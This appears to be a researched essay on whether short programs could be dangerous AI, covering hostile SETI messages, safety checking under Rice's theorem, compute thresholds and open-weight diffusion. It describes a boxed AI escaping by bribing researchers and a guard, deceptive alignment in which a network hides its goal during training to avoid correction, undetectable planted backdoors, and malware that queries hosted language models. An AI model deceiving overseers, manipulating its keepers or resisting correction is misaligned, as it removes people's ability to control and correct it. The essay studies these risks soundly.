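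Training methods are harder to test than proofs, though. Lean checks each step of a proof with certainty, while a training experiment takes time and money and gives a noisy result, so a small improvement is easy to confuse with luck. This would matter less for the kind of algorithm Byrnes has in mind, because a thousandfold saving would be obvious in a single run, and the difficulty would be thinking of the algorithm.

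## Could a dangerous program be hidden in an ordinary file or inside a trained network?

If a generally capable program can be short, someone might receive one without knowing what it is. Researchers first studied this possibility in the case of a message from another civilisation. The case is useful even if no such message ever arrives, because the receivers would know nothing about the senders and could examine only the message.

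### A message from space

Astronomers in SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, look for artificial signals from other stars. In *The Ultimate Hacker*, the physicist Carrigan (2004) warned that such a signal might contain harmful software and suggested ways to decontaminate it. He was answering people who thought the peculiar design of our computers would protect them like a firewall.

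A reader's comment under Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006), an article about his later work, distinguishes two dangers, a virus and a Trojan horse. A virus has to exploit a weakness in a particular kind of computer, which a sender many light years away could not know about. A Trojan horse only has to describe a simple computer and supply a program for it, which people then run themselves.

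In *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, McConnell (2021) explains how a message could teach its readers a programming language. Readers could work out from lines such as "1 ? 1 = 2" and "1 ? 2 = 3" that the unknown symbol means addition, and similar examples could introduce comparisons, variables and the other parts of a small language. Honest senders would also have reasons to include programs, for example to unpack compressed pictures. He estimates that a program simulating the orbits of 1,000 objects would take less than 100 kilobytes, including the objects' starting positions and velocities.

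In *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, the risk researcher Turchin describes the Trojan-horse scenario. A beacon draws attention to a weaker signal, which contains pictures, the design of a simple computer, a program and some bait, such as a promise to cure all diseases. Many groups receive the message, and eventually one of them runs the program. The program is an AI that takes over the planet and uses it to transmit the same message to other stars.

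The scenario requires a program small enough to send. In a later paper, Turchin, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, lists a small "seed AI" among the necessary conditions. This is Yudkowsky's term for a minimal program that can learn and improve itself while keeping its original goal. The later paper also suggests a transmission rate of about 100 bits a second, which gives the following times:

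| Program | Size | Time to send once |
|---|---|---|
| Seed AI, lowest estimate | 300 KB | 7 hours |
| Seed AI, estimated from the genome | 15 MB | 2 weeks |
| A human mind | 1 GB | 2.5 years |
| A large language model | 400 GB | 1,000 years |

The table uses 300 kilobytes for the first article's "hundreds of kilobytes". The same passage in the article also gives 15 megabytes, by assigning 3% of a 500-megabyte genome to the brain. In the comments, Turchin revised the figure to less than a gigabyte, and the later paper uses a gigabyte, which it credits to Carrigan. The genome figure is the length of a learning program, which would still have to learn after it was received, whereas the figure for a human mind is closer to the length of a finished system. A powerful transmitter could send a program of any of these sizes much faster.

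Readers on LessWrong raised several objections. One was that the message could only affect a civilisation that had radio telescopes and computers but no powerful AI of its own, a stage that might last a few decades, whereas self-replicating probes could also take over lifeless planets. Turchin replied that radio travels faster. In the time a signal takes to reach a given distance, probes travelling at 80% of the speed of light would cover only 51% of the volume the signal covers. But that comparison counts all of space, and a signal would have no effect in most of it.

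Another reader doubted that strangers could decode a message without shared conventions. A commenter replied with a coded message that introduced numbers and arithmetic using only two colours of flashes. A third person decoded enough of it to find two mistakes, though both the sender and the decoder were human. On Centauri Dreams, a retired programmer recalled struggling to understand code that he and his colleagues had recently written, but others pointed out that security researchers regularly analyse hostile programs without the source code. Decoding therefore seems hard but may be possible.

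The strongest objection is that the chain of events is improbable. Turchin estimated a 1.6% chance of human extinction this century by multiplying six guesses, including a 10% chance that another civilisation exists within range and a 90% chance that a small enough program is possible. One reader said this amounted to writing a scary story and then believing it. The later paper calls the risk minor because the conditions are unlikely to occur together.

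### Can anyone make such a message safe?

*Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* (Hippke and Learned, 2018) argues that nobody could be certain that a complex message was harmless. People could study a simple picture on paper, but a long message would require a computer, and unpacking a compressed one would mean running the senders' instructions.

Hippke and Learned imagine a message containing an AI that offers to answer questions. A cautious government runs it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with fusion bombs ready to destroy it. Researchers have to talk to the AI, since otherwise there would be no point in running it. It offers them a cure for cancer in return for 10% more computing power, or offers a guard a cure for the guard's dying daughter. News of its imprisonment gets out, and some people campaign for its release. Hippke and Learned conclude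 that if the AI has some chance of escaping in any given period, it will eventually escape.

That conclusion holds only if the yearly chance of escape stays high enough. At a constant 1% a year, the AI has a 63% chance of escaping within a century. If the chance starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2%. The researchers could also end the experiment. The more modest claim that no inspection can guarantee safety still holds. Hippke and Learned themselves consider the risk very small and strongly encourage people to read any message that arrives. They add that we should not send programs to anyone else.

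In its *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), the International Academy of Astronautics asks discoverers to publish a confirmed signal's data, including any content they detect, and to send no reply before international consultations. The declaration has no rule against running a program found in a signal, although Turchin had proposed one. In January, while the declaration was still a draft, *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026) reported that Michael Garrett, who led the revision, considered the concern legitimate but thought the instructions on handling data safely would reduce the risk indirectly.

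### Is any file too small?

There is no size below which a file must be harmless, though such a limit would be useful because people open files from strangers every day. The reason no limit exists is different for each of the four lengths.

A program of a few kilobytes could probably be generally capable if running time did not matter. It would fit in almost any file, but it would be harmless because its first useful computation would take longer than the remaining lifetime of the stars.

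The code that trains a language model is also small enough to go unnoticed, but the owner of an infected computer would notice it running long before the program had learned anything dangerous. Downloading 40 terabytes of training text would take 37 days over a connection of 100 megabits a second. A good laptop that performs 10^13 operations a second would then need about 63,000 years to match GPT-4's training. Specialised processors could do it in months, but at 700 watts each they would use about 4 gigawatt-hours of electricity, nearly as much as 400 American homes use in a year.

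This protection depends on how efficiently a program can learn. If Steven Byrnes is right that a brain-like program would need only a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, training it would take about as much electricity as one American home uses in four and a half months. The laptop would still need 63 years, but anyone with a few dozen specialised processors could finish within weeks and attract little attention.

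A finished system needs no training, so its size matters more. The smallest models with broad abilities take up a few gigabytes, about as much as a film. The 16-megabyte models from OpenAI's contest were far less capable, which suggests that a file of a few megabytes is unlikely to contain a capable system, but doesn't prove it. One of Turchin's readers pointed out that Chaitin's theorem limits only what people can prove about complexity. Another had taken the theorem as a reason to think that a seed AI could fit in a few hundred kilobytes.

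The add-on length has no useful minimum. A web address is enough for a computer that can reach a model, just as the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for someone who owns the play.

Some malicious programs already use models hosted elsewhere this way. In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported a small program called LAMEHUG that sent prompts to a Qwen model hosted online and ran the commands it returned. In November 2025 Google's Threat Intelligence Group described more programs of this type, including an experimental one that prompted Google's Gemini to rewrite the program's code. Google judged that this program could not break into a network. In February 2026 the group reported another program that obtained part of its code from Gemini while running.

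Such a program can be small because the model stays on a company's servers. Scanning the file for an AI system would find nothing, because the file doesn't contain one. But the program stops working properly if it loses its connection, and the company that hosts the model can study the requests and cut off access. A program that included its own model would avoid both problems, but it would take up gigabytes.

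### What a test of a program can guarantee

If a file's size cannot show whether it is safe, one could try to determine what the program in it will do. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in the early 1950s, sets a limit on this. Suppose a test could always determine correctly whether any given program will ever delete a certain file. Someone could then write a program that runs the test on its own code, deletes the file if the test returns "no", and stops without deleting it if the test returns "yes". The test would be wrong either way, so no such test can exist.

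Rice showed that the same holds for every question about what programs do, except questions with the same answer for all programs. The problem also arises for programs that don't refer to themselves. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture and remains unproved. It is a few lines long and easy to read. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10^18, so any practical trial run will make the program look safe.

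The theorem rules out only a single test that always finishes and is right about every program. A test can still be right about many programs and give no answer for the rest. The theorem also concerns only a program's behaviour, not its text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the example of whether a program's description has at most 100 states, which a computer can settle by counting. Rules about a program's text are therefore possible, and some of them guarantee good behaviour. For example, a program with no means of deleting files will never delete one.

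Engineers rely on several methods that the theorem allows:

| Method | Example | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Do not run the program | Reading a message on paper | Anything useful the program does |
| Accept only a restricted kind of program | The checker for add-on programs in the Linux kernel | Some safe programs |
| Require a proof of safety with the program | Proof-carrying code | Safe programs that come without a proof |
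| Limit the running time | Ethereum's limit on the computation in each transaction | Programs that need longer |
| Block forbidden actions as they happen | A sandbox, or isolated environment | Protection against harms that nobody listed |

Pérez-Acle shows that any checker that certifies only safe programs, as some of these methods do, must fail to certify some safe program of roughly its own length. He built such programs for four simple checkers of 64 to 409 characters by adding fewer than 950 characters to each checker. This limit is inconvenient but not dangerous, because a cautious user can reject everything the checker does not certify.

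A time limit makes exact answers possible. A checker can find out whether a program will do something forbidden in its first million steps by running it in isolation for a million steps. Provably, no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case.

Most programs are far easier to judge. He also tested 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% performed a forbidden action. Running them for only 8 steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but running them for 128 steps caught every unsafe program he could identify. Hard cases are rare among random programs, but someone trying to get a dangerous program past a checker would not choose one at random.

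Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) apply the theorem to AI in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They conclude that developers should build systems from parts with proven properties, rather than train an arbitrary model and then try to show that it is safe. They would also require every system to stop after a finite number of steps. Their advice is sound in principle, but today's large language models are trained, and nobody has proved how one will behave.

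Defining the harm is even harder. A checker can look for a particular action, such as deleting a file, but a generally capable program could do great damage using only actions that the rules allow. A perfect test for forbidden instructions would not stop the AI on the Moon, because it gets out by talking to people, which is what it was meant to do.

### Programs that training might find

A trained network could also contain a dangerous program. A language model takes a fixed number of steps to produce each token, so checking a single output doesn't raise the problem of programs that might run forever. But no one can test every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different inputs of 100 tokens. When a model can also write notes, read them back and run other software without a time limit, Rice's theorem becomes relevant again.

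Someone might put dangerous behaviour in a trained network on purpose. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can in some cases plant a backdoor that no feasible test will detect.

Such a program might also appear in a trained network without anyone intending it, as Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Suppose a network has to solve a million mazes, and each route takes 100 bits to write down. Storing all the routes would take 100 million bits, while a general method for searching a maze might take a few thousand and would also work on new mazes. If training favours simple solutions, it may therefore produce a network that searches. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network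 a mesa-optimizer, meaning an optimiser that another optimiser has found.

A search needs a goal, and training does not set that goal directly. If the exit of every training maze is green, the network might learn to look for the exit or for green things. Either goal would score perfectly in training, but the two would lead to different behavior in a maze with a green wall and a red exit. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a worse possibility, which they call deceptive alignment. A network that understood its situation could pursue the intended goal during training to keep its own goal from being changed, then pursue its own goal afterwards.

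The argument from simplicity is weaker than the maze example suggests. A short search routine may need many steps, but a network has a fixed number of layers to produce each output. This limit favours stored answers and rules of thumb, which take less time but more space, and a model with 400 gigabytes of weights has plenty of space. Saving a few megabytes may make little difference to training, and researchers do not know how strongly training favours compact solutions at this scale.

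In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object to the related argument that training will probably produce a deceptive network because far more goals would lead a network to deceive its trainers than to be honest with them. They reply that the same reasoning predicts that networks will fail on new data, because far more functions fit the training examples and fail elsewhere than fit them and keep working. In practice, trained networks often do well on new data. This undermines the counting argument, but it does not show which goals training favours.

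Erik Jenner and colleagues found some direct evidence that networks learn to search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) examines the network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. In positions with one clear best line of play, the researchers could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy. Changing that activity also affected the network's choice of move. So training can produce look-ahead without anyone programming it, at least in a game where looking ahead is very useful. The network was still searching for good chess moves, as its developers intended, so the study is not evidence of a hidden goal.

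### Harmful reasoners in Solomonoff's prior

Paul Christiano described a stranger possibility in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016). The universal prior is the set of starting weights that Solomonoff induction gives to programs. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings evolve in some of these.
2. The beings work out that people elsewhere might use Solomonoff induction to make important decisions, and that their own universe is one of the programs it considers.
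3. They choose a place in their universe that is easy to specify, and write data there that match what such a predictor has been observing.
4. The program that simulates their universe and reads out those data therefore fits the record and keeps its weight.
5. At a critical moment, the beings change the data to influence the decision.

These programs would matter only if they had more weight than the true explanation, and Christiano argues that they might. The true program has to describe our universe and then pick out one stream of data in it, such as the readings of a particular camera, which could take a great many bits. The beings can concentrate on the streams that people use for important decisions, so their program may need fewer bits to specify the right one, and each bit saved doubles the program's weight.

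One reply is that a predictor soon discards programs that give wrong predictions. Each wrong guess by the predictor eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. If the harmful programs together start with a thousand times the weight of the true one, the predictor can make at most nine mistakes before the true program has most of the weight. This limit is reassuring for weather forecasts, but not for decisions where one mistake would be a disaster.

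The beings would also have to work out which predictors exist and what those predictors observe, in a universe the beings have no contact with, and it is doubtful that they could. A civilisation with enormous computing power might manage this by simulating many universes, but nobody knows whether it would save enough bits to outweigh the true program.

The strongest reply is that no real predictor could run these programs. Simulating the atoms of one developing brain would take about 10^47 operations, and simulating a universe with a civilisation in it would take far more. Levin's complexity measure would not reliably exclude such programs, since even 10^100 steps add only about 332 bits to a program's score. But every real computer has a fixed limit on running time, which would exclude them. Hubinger and colleagues' worry still applies under that limit, because a network can learn to search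 without simulating a universe.

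## How far would a short program ease the spread of dangerous AI?

A dangerous program has to be small to be hidden in a file, but one that people want will spread openly, and its size may then matter less than what else they need to use it. To build a large language model, a group needs the idea behind it, training code, text, chips and skilled engineers. A group that has the finished weights can skip the training and needs only enough chips and skill to run the model.

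| What spreads | Size | How it spreads | Can anyone take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The idea | A sentence to a few dozen pages | Papers, conversations, staff who change employer, independent discovery | No |
| Training code | Tens of kilobytes or more | Copying, in about a second | Not once outsiders have it |
| Weights | A few gigabytes to over a terabyte | Copying, in minutes to days | Not after a public release or a theft |
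| Training text | About 40 terabytes | Much of it is already on the web | No |
| Chips | Physical goods | Sale and rental | Partly, since a cloud company can end a rental |
| Skill | Years of practice | Teaching and hiring | No |

The next table gives copying times for a home connection that receives 100 megabits a second and sends 10.

| File | Example | Time to receive | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|
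| 100 KB | Training code | 0.008 seconds | 0.08 seconds |
| 16 MB | A model from OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest | 1.3 seconds | 13 seconds |
| 10 GB | A model for a gaming graphics card | 13 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 1 TB | A very large model | 22 hours | 9 days |

If everyone who has a file sends it to one new person at a time, ten rounds turn one copy into 1,024. Ten rounds over home connections take about 22 hours for the 10-gigabyte file and three months for the terabyte. A public website can serve thousands of people at once, so each of them could download the terabyte in less than a day.

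Running a very large model is harder than downloading it. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026 as a model whose weights anyone can download. It has 2.8 trillion weights, or 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits each. A home connection could download that in 31 hours, but just holding it in memory would take 18 Nvidia H100 processors with 80 gigabytes each. A shorter finished system therefore increases the number of people who can run a model far more than the number who can obtain it.

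Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a company that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up control over how people use the model.

### From the frontier to a gaming graphics card

Open-weight models are models with published weights, and most of the very best models are closed. The delay before an open-weight model matches the best closed one is a rough measure of how fast a dangerous ability might spread. Edwards and Emberson (2026) estimated this delay for the research group Epoch AI in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*. Using an index that combines many benchmarks, they found an average delay of four months since January 2026. An earlier estimate, from October 2025, was about three months, according to Epoch AI's list of findings, *Open-weight models*.

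Tests of particular skills mostly show longer delays. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, compared the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, with earlier closed models on hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a closed model four months older on short tasks and one seven months older on longer tasks. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found a larger gap on the eight whose questions are private, so that developers cannot train their models to answer them.

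| What the researchers compared | Source | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks combined | Edwards and Emberson, May 2026 | 4 months |
| Public benchmarks | *How far behind are open models* | 4–6 months |
| Private benchmarks | *How far behind are open models* | 8–10 months |
| Hacking | AISI, July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | Epoch AI, September 2026 | About 7 months |
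| Hacking | Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

Edwards and Emberson add that their figure probably understates the gap, because leading companies do not always release their best models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but that it was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

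Models that can run on a single gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500, take longer to match the best models. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated the delay at 6 to 12 months. OpenAI's o1 scored 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions in December 2024. In July 2025, a model with 32 billion weights, small enough for one card when compressed, scored 74%. Epoch warns that developers may tune small models for the benchmarks, so the delay in practical use could be longer.

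More recent evidence is mixed. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that in May 2026 a 15-gigabyte Qwen model scored 46 on an index of general ability, while the best model that fitted on a high-end laptop scored 47 at 81 gigabytes. But Ahmad Osman, a speaker at the AI Engineer conference, forecasts that a model running on a gaming card will not match GLM-5.2 until late 2027, and he calls this forecast conservative (AI Engineer, 2026). GLM-5.2 was already four to seven months behind on hacking, so the total delay for that skill would be roughly two years.

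### Why the leaders can stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues use a simple model to explain how an ability can spread while the largest companies keep their lead. A developer invests i dollars in computation, and the price of hardware determines how many operations, f_h(i), that buys. The quality of the algorithms then determines the performance p of the trained model:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Each year, hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, which has two effects. More developers can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and every developer, including the largest, gets better performance for the same money (the performance effect).

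The cost of training a program can fall quickly. Training one to classify photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Every nine months, better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition, while the computation a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. Together, these trends divide the cost of training by about 13 every two years.

Suppose training gets ten times cheaper every two years and everyone's budget stays the same. At the start, ability X costs $1 billion to train and ability Y costs $100 billion.

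| Year | Cost of X | Cost of Y | $1 billion buys | $10 million buys | $10,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $100 billion | X | neither | neither |
| 4 | $10 million | $1 billion | X and Y | X | neither |
| 8 | $100,000 | $10 million | X and Y | X and Y | neither |
| 10 | $10,000 | $1 million | X and Y | X and Y | X |

The smaller company gets X in year 4, just as the larger one gets Y. If efficiency grows by a factor g each year, the delay between two developers is

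delay = ln(ratio of their budgets) / ln g.

Here g is about 3.2, so a hundredfold difference in budget means a four-year delay. The largest developers have also increased their spending. If the billion-dollar company increases its spending tenfold every two years, it gets Y in year 2, while the smaller one still gets it in year 8.

Measured delays are much shorter than this. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained its open-weight model Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Under the example's assumptions, that difference would give a delay of about two years. But Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. Either the computation needed to train language models is falling much faster than in the example, or smaller developers get help that the basic model leaves out. Pilz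 and colleagues mention several kinds, including published weights, leaks, employees who change companies, and discoveries that two groups make independently.

### When the leaders' advantage protects other people

The first company to build a model with a dangerous ability has some time to help everyone else prepare. If the model is good at finding security holes, programmers can use it to close those holes before weaker models can exploit them. This protects other people only if programmers act in time and the fixes reach users.

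Both conditions can fail. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, another open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had already published the fixes, which reveal where the vulnerabilities are, but users had not yet received the updates.

In biology, a better model may not help the defender enough. Pilz and colleagues give the example of somebody using a fairly good protein model to design a toxic agent. A much better model might still fail to find a cure, and even if it found one, manufacturers would have to produce it and deliver it to patients.

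The leaders' advantage also shrinks if an ability has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a richer developer can no longer build one that is noticeably better. If a dangerous ability has a similar ceiling, the leaders will reach it and others will catch up. A large company could still run more copies of its model, but whether that protects anyone depends on whether the ability helps attackers or defenders more.

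None of this helps if the leading developer's own model causes the harm. The first developer to reach a dangerous ability has the least experience with it, and Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may not notice every such ability before they release a model.

### Guarding the weights

A shorter finished system is easier to steal. Suppose a developer's security system raises an alarm if more than one megabit a second leaves the servers that hold the model's weights. A thief who stayed below that limit would need 93 days to copy a terabyte but only 22 hours to copy 10 gigabytes. The limit would not stop an employee with physical access, because a memory card the size of a fingernail can hold a terabyte.

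Even perfect security protects only one company's files. Other developers can train a model with the same abilities and publish it, and by the estimates above they have usually done so within about ten months. Customers can also train a smaller model on a closed model's answers. DeepSeek used this method, called distillation, with its own R1.

Guarding the weights is still worthwhile, because the newest abilities usually appear in large models first. While a model is months ahead of anything public, a thief would gain abilities that defenders have not yet prepared for. Once an open-weight model of 10 gigabytes can do the same things, guarding the original no longer keeps those abilities from anyone.

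### Keeping the idea secret

Developers can also try to keep their methods secret. Pilz and colleagues note that OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy has not kept competitors far behind. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months.

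OpenAI, for example, released its reasoning model o1-mini in September 2024 and described its training only in general terms. Eleven weeks later, Alibaba's Qwen team released an open-weight reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, which scored 56% on a set of science questions where o1-mini scored 60%. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1's weights and an account of its training, and one of the smaller models based on R1 scored 62% on the same questions. Some of this work probably began before OpenAI's release, but the release also showed competitors that the approach worked, which gave them a good reason to invest in it.

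Secrecy can itself reveal information. American physicists began to withhold papers on nuclear fission in 1940. Two years later the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the subject had disappeared from their journals, concluded that the United States was working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

In the 1990s, supporters of the encryption program PGP got around US export controls on encryption software by printing its source code as books, which the rules did not cover. Readers abroad scanned the pages and rebuilt the program. This was possible because the program was short. A 400-gigabyte model would fill about 130 million pages, too many to print and scan, but the code that trains such a model could fit in a single book.

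The government is now considering its strictest limits on cryptography since then. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government and are not publishing their methods. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency. The NSA is also considering whether to require that researchers have security clearances for such work and show it important results first. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that officials feared China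 might steal the research and that it is unclear whether every company paused.

*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. Goldwasser is a cryptographer who co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which supports her view.

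A rough calculation shows how much a pause might achieve. If ten groups each have a 10% chance of making a discovery in a given year, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. If three of them pause, it falls only to 52%. A pause by the three strongest groups would lower it further, because their chances are better than average.

Even a short delay is useful here because a replacement for the weak encryption already exists. Newer standards rely on different mathematics, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to them in the first half of 2027. Every month of secrecy gives other organisations more time to do the same, although messages someone has already recorded will remain vulnerable.

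Secrecy about a learning algorithm would be harder to keep and might matter more. As long as training takes a data centre, someone who steals the code still needs one. If Steven Byrnes is right that an undiscovered algorithm could train a human-level program on one gaming processor, millions of people already have the hardware and lack only the algorithm. An employee could memorise an algorithm that short, and another group could discover it independently. Secrecy might still gain some time, but it is less clear than with the weak encryption how people should use that time, because no replacement is ready.

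### What else an attacker needs

An attacker needs more than a dangerous program to do great harm. Someone who wants to spread a disease must still obtain materials, equip a laboratory and carry out delicate work, and a program that can advise on these tasks may be unable to perform them. The harm also depends on the target's defences and on how many copies of the program the attacker can run. A person with one graphics card can run a few copies of a small model, while a large company can run many thousands of copies of a better one.

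The encryption weaknesses show how much scale can matter. According to VandeHei, the companies have not broken the encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. A thief who stole only their method would still need that computing power.

People disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more when everyone has the same model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a security breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a criminal group can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

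The need for physical means is a much weaker safeguard against software-only attacks. The attacks on six Firefox releases cost about $1,000 each, and none required a laboratory. An attacker can also rent computing power or steal access to it, and a sufficiently capable program could pay or persuade people to do physical work.

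## Can limits on computing power work if the program is short?

A short program would not by itself defeat rules based on computing power, or compute, because a program's length and the compute it needs are different quantities. Compute here means the computing power that someone who has the program must still use to get useful results from it, including any training. AIXItl is short but could never finish running. Tables of perfect chess endgame play are enormous but quick to use. The table below gives examples of each combination.

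| | Little compute | Enormous compute |
|---|---|---|
| Short program | A routine that sorts a list; the brain-like learner that Steven Byrnes expects | AIXItl; the code that trains a large language model |
| Long program | Tables of perfect chess endings; a finished 10-gigabyte language model | A finished terabyte-sized model that works on one problem for weeks |

Limits on computing power can restrain programs that still need a lot of training, whether they are short or long. Anyone can already download code for training a language model, so the main thing keeping most people from building a large one is the compute. Making the code ten times shorter would not change this. The limits do little about programs that are already trained, even long ones, because someone who downloads a finished 10-gigabyte model doesn't have to train anything.

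For a language model, compute does depend partly on the number of weights. A common rule of thumb is

training operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens.

A model with 200 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^25 operations. A developer could spend the same compute on a model with 20 billion weights by training it on 100 trillion tokens, repeating some text if necessary. At 16 bits per weight, the smaller model would take up 40 gigabytes and the larger one 400. So a limit on training compute does not set a minimum size for the finished model.

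### Why regulators count operations

Regulators want to identify potentially dangerous models early, preferably before training starts. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is currently the best measure for this purpose. A developer can calculate it in advance from the planned number of weights and tokens. A cloud company can check it from the number of chips and the hours they ran, without seeing the developer's code or data. It is also hard to cheat, because using less compute with the same algorithm produces a weaker model, whereas a developer might lower a model's score on a test without making the model much less capable.

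Large runs are also expensive, so a compute threshold does not affect most small companies and universities. Heim and Koessler estimated that in 2024, renting the chips cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26. These figures exclude salaries and earlier experiments.

They nevertheless call compute a very crude proxy for risk. More compute usually leads to better predictions, better predictions to greater ability, and greater ability to greater risk, but there are exceptions at every step.

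### The thresholds in December 2026

| Rule | Operations | Status | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties apply since August 2025 | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, guard against theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | In force since January 2026 | Publish safety information, report serious incidents |
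| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | Notify the government, share test results, protect the weights |

Most of the duties in both state laws apply only to developers with annual revenues above $500 million. A small company could therefore exceed the compute threshold and still avoid most of them.

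The laws also have to specify which operations count. The EU includes fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and generating artificial training data. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run. Fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the computation, and many companies may fine-tune the same model. If fine-tuning counted, each of them would have to measure and report again.

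A fixed threshold covers more models every year, because developers keep spending more on compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 165 models will have passed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 will have passed 10^26. This growth is a reason to raise the thresholds, but better algorithms are a reason to lower them, because a model can then reach the same ability with less compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can update the EU's threshold without full approval from Parliament.

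### Bills in Congress

Congress has not yet passed a law on frontier AI models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, described three serious proposals as of 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

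The FRONTIER Act is the least strict of these proposals. Its original version, from July, set duties that varied with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

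The SAFE draft is also the only one of the three that would let the government slow development directly. CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or what goes into developing them, which might include compute. A limit on capabilities would apply no matter how little compute a model needed, but to enforce it, the government would have to know who was building the model. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start.

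None of the three would override stronger state laws, so California and New York could keep their thresholds. An earlier federal draft would have blocked state laws about developing AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

### What a gaming card can do

If a good gaming card can perform 10^14 training operations a second without a break, it would take 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations.

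Byrnes's guess for training a brain-like program, a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, would take the same card about six years.

| Training run | Operations | One gaming card | 100 gaming cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's guess | 2 × 10^22 | 6 years | 23 days |
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 3,200 years | 32 years |
| California threshold | 10^26 | 32,000 years | 320 years |

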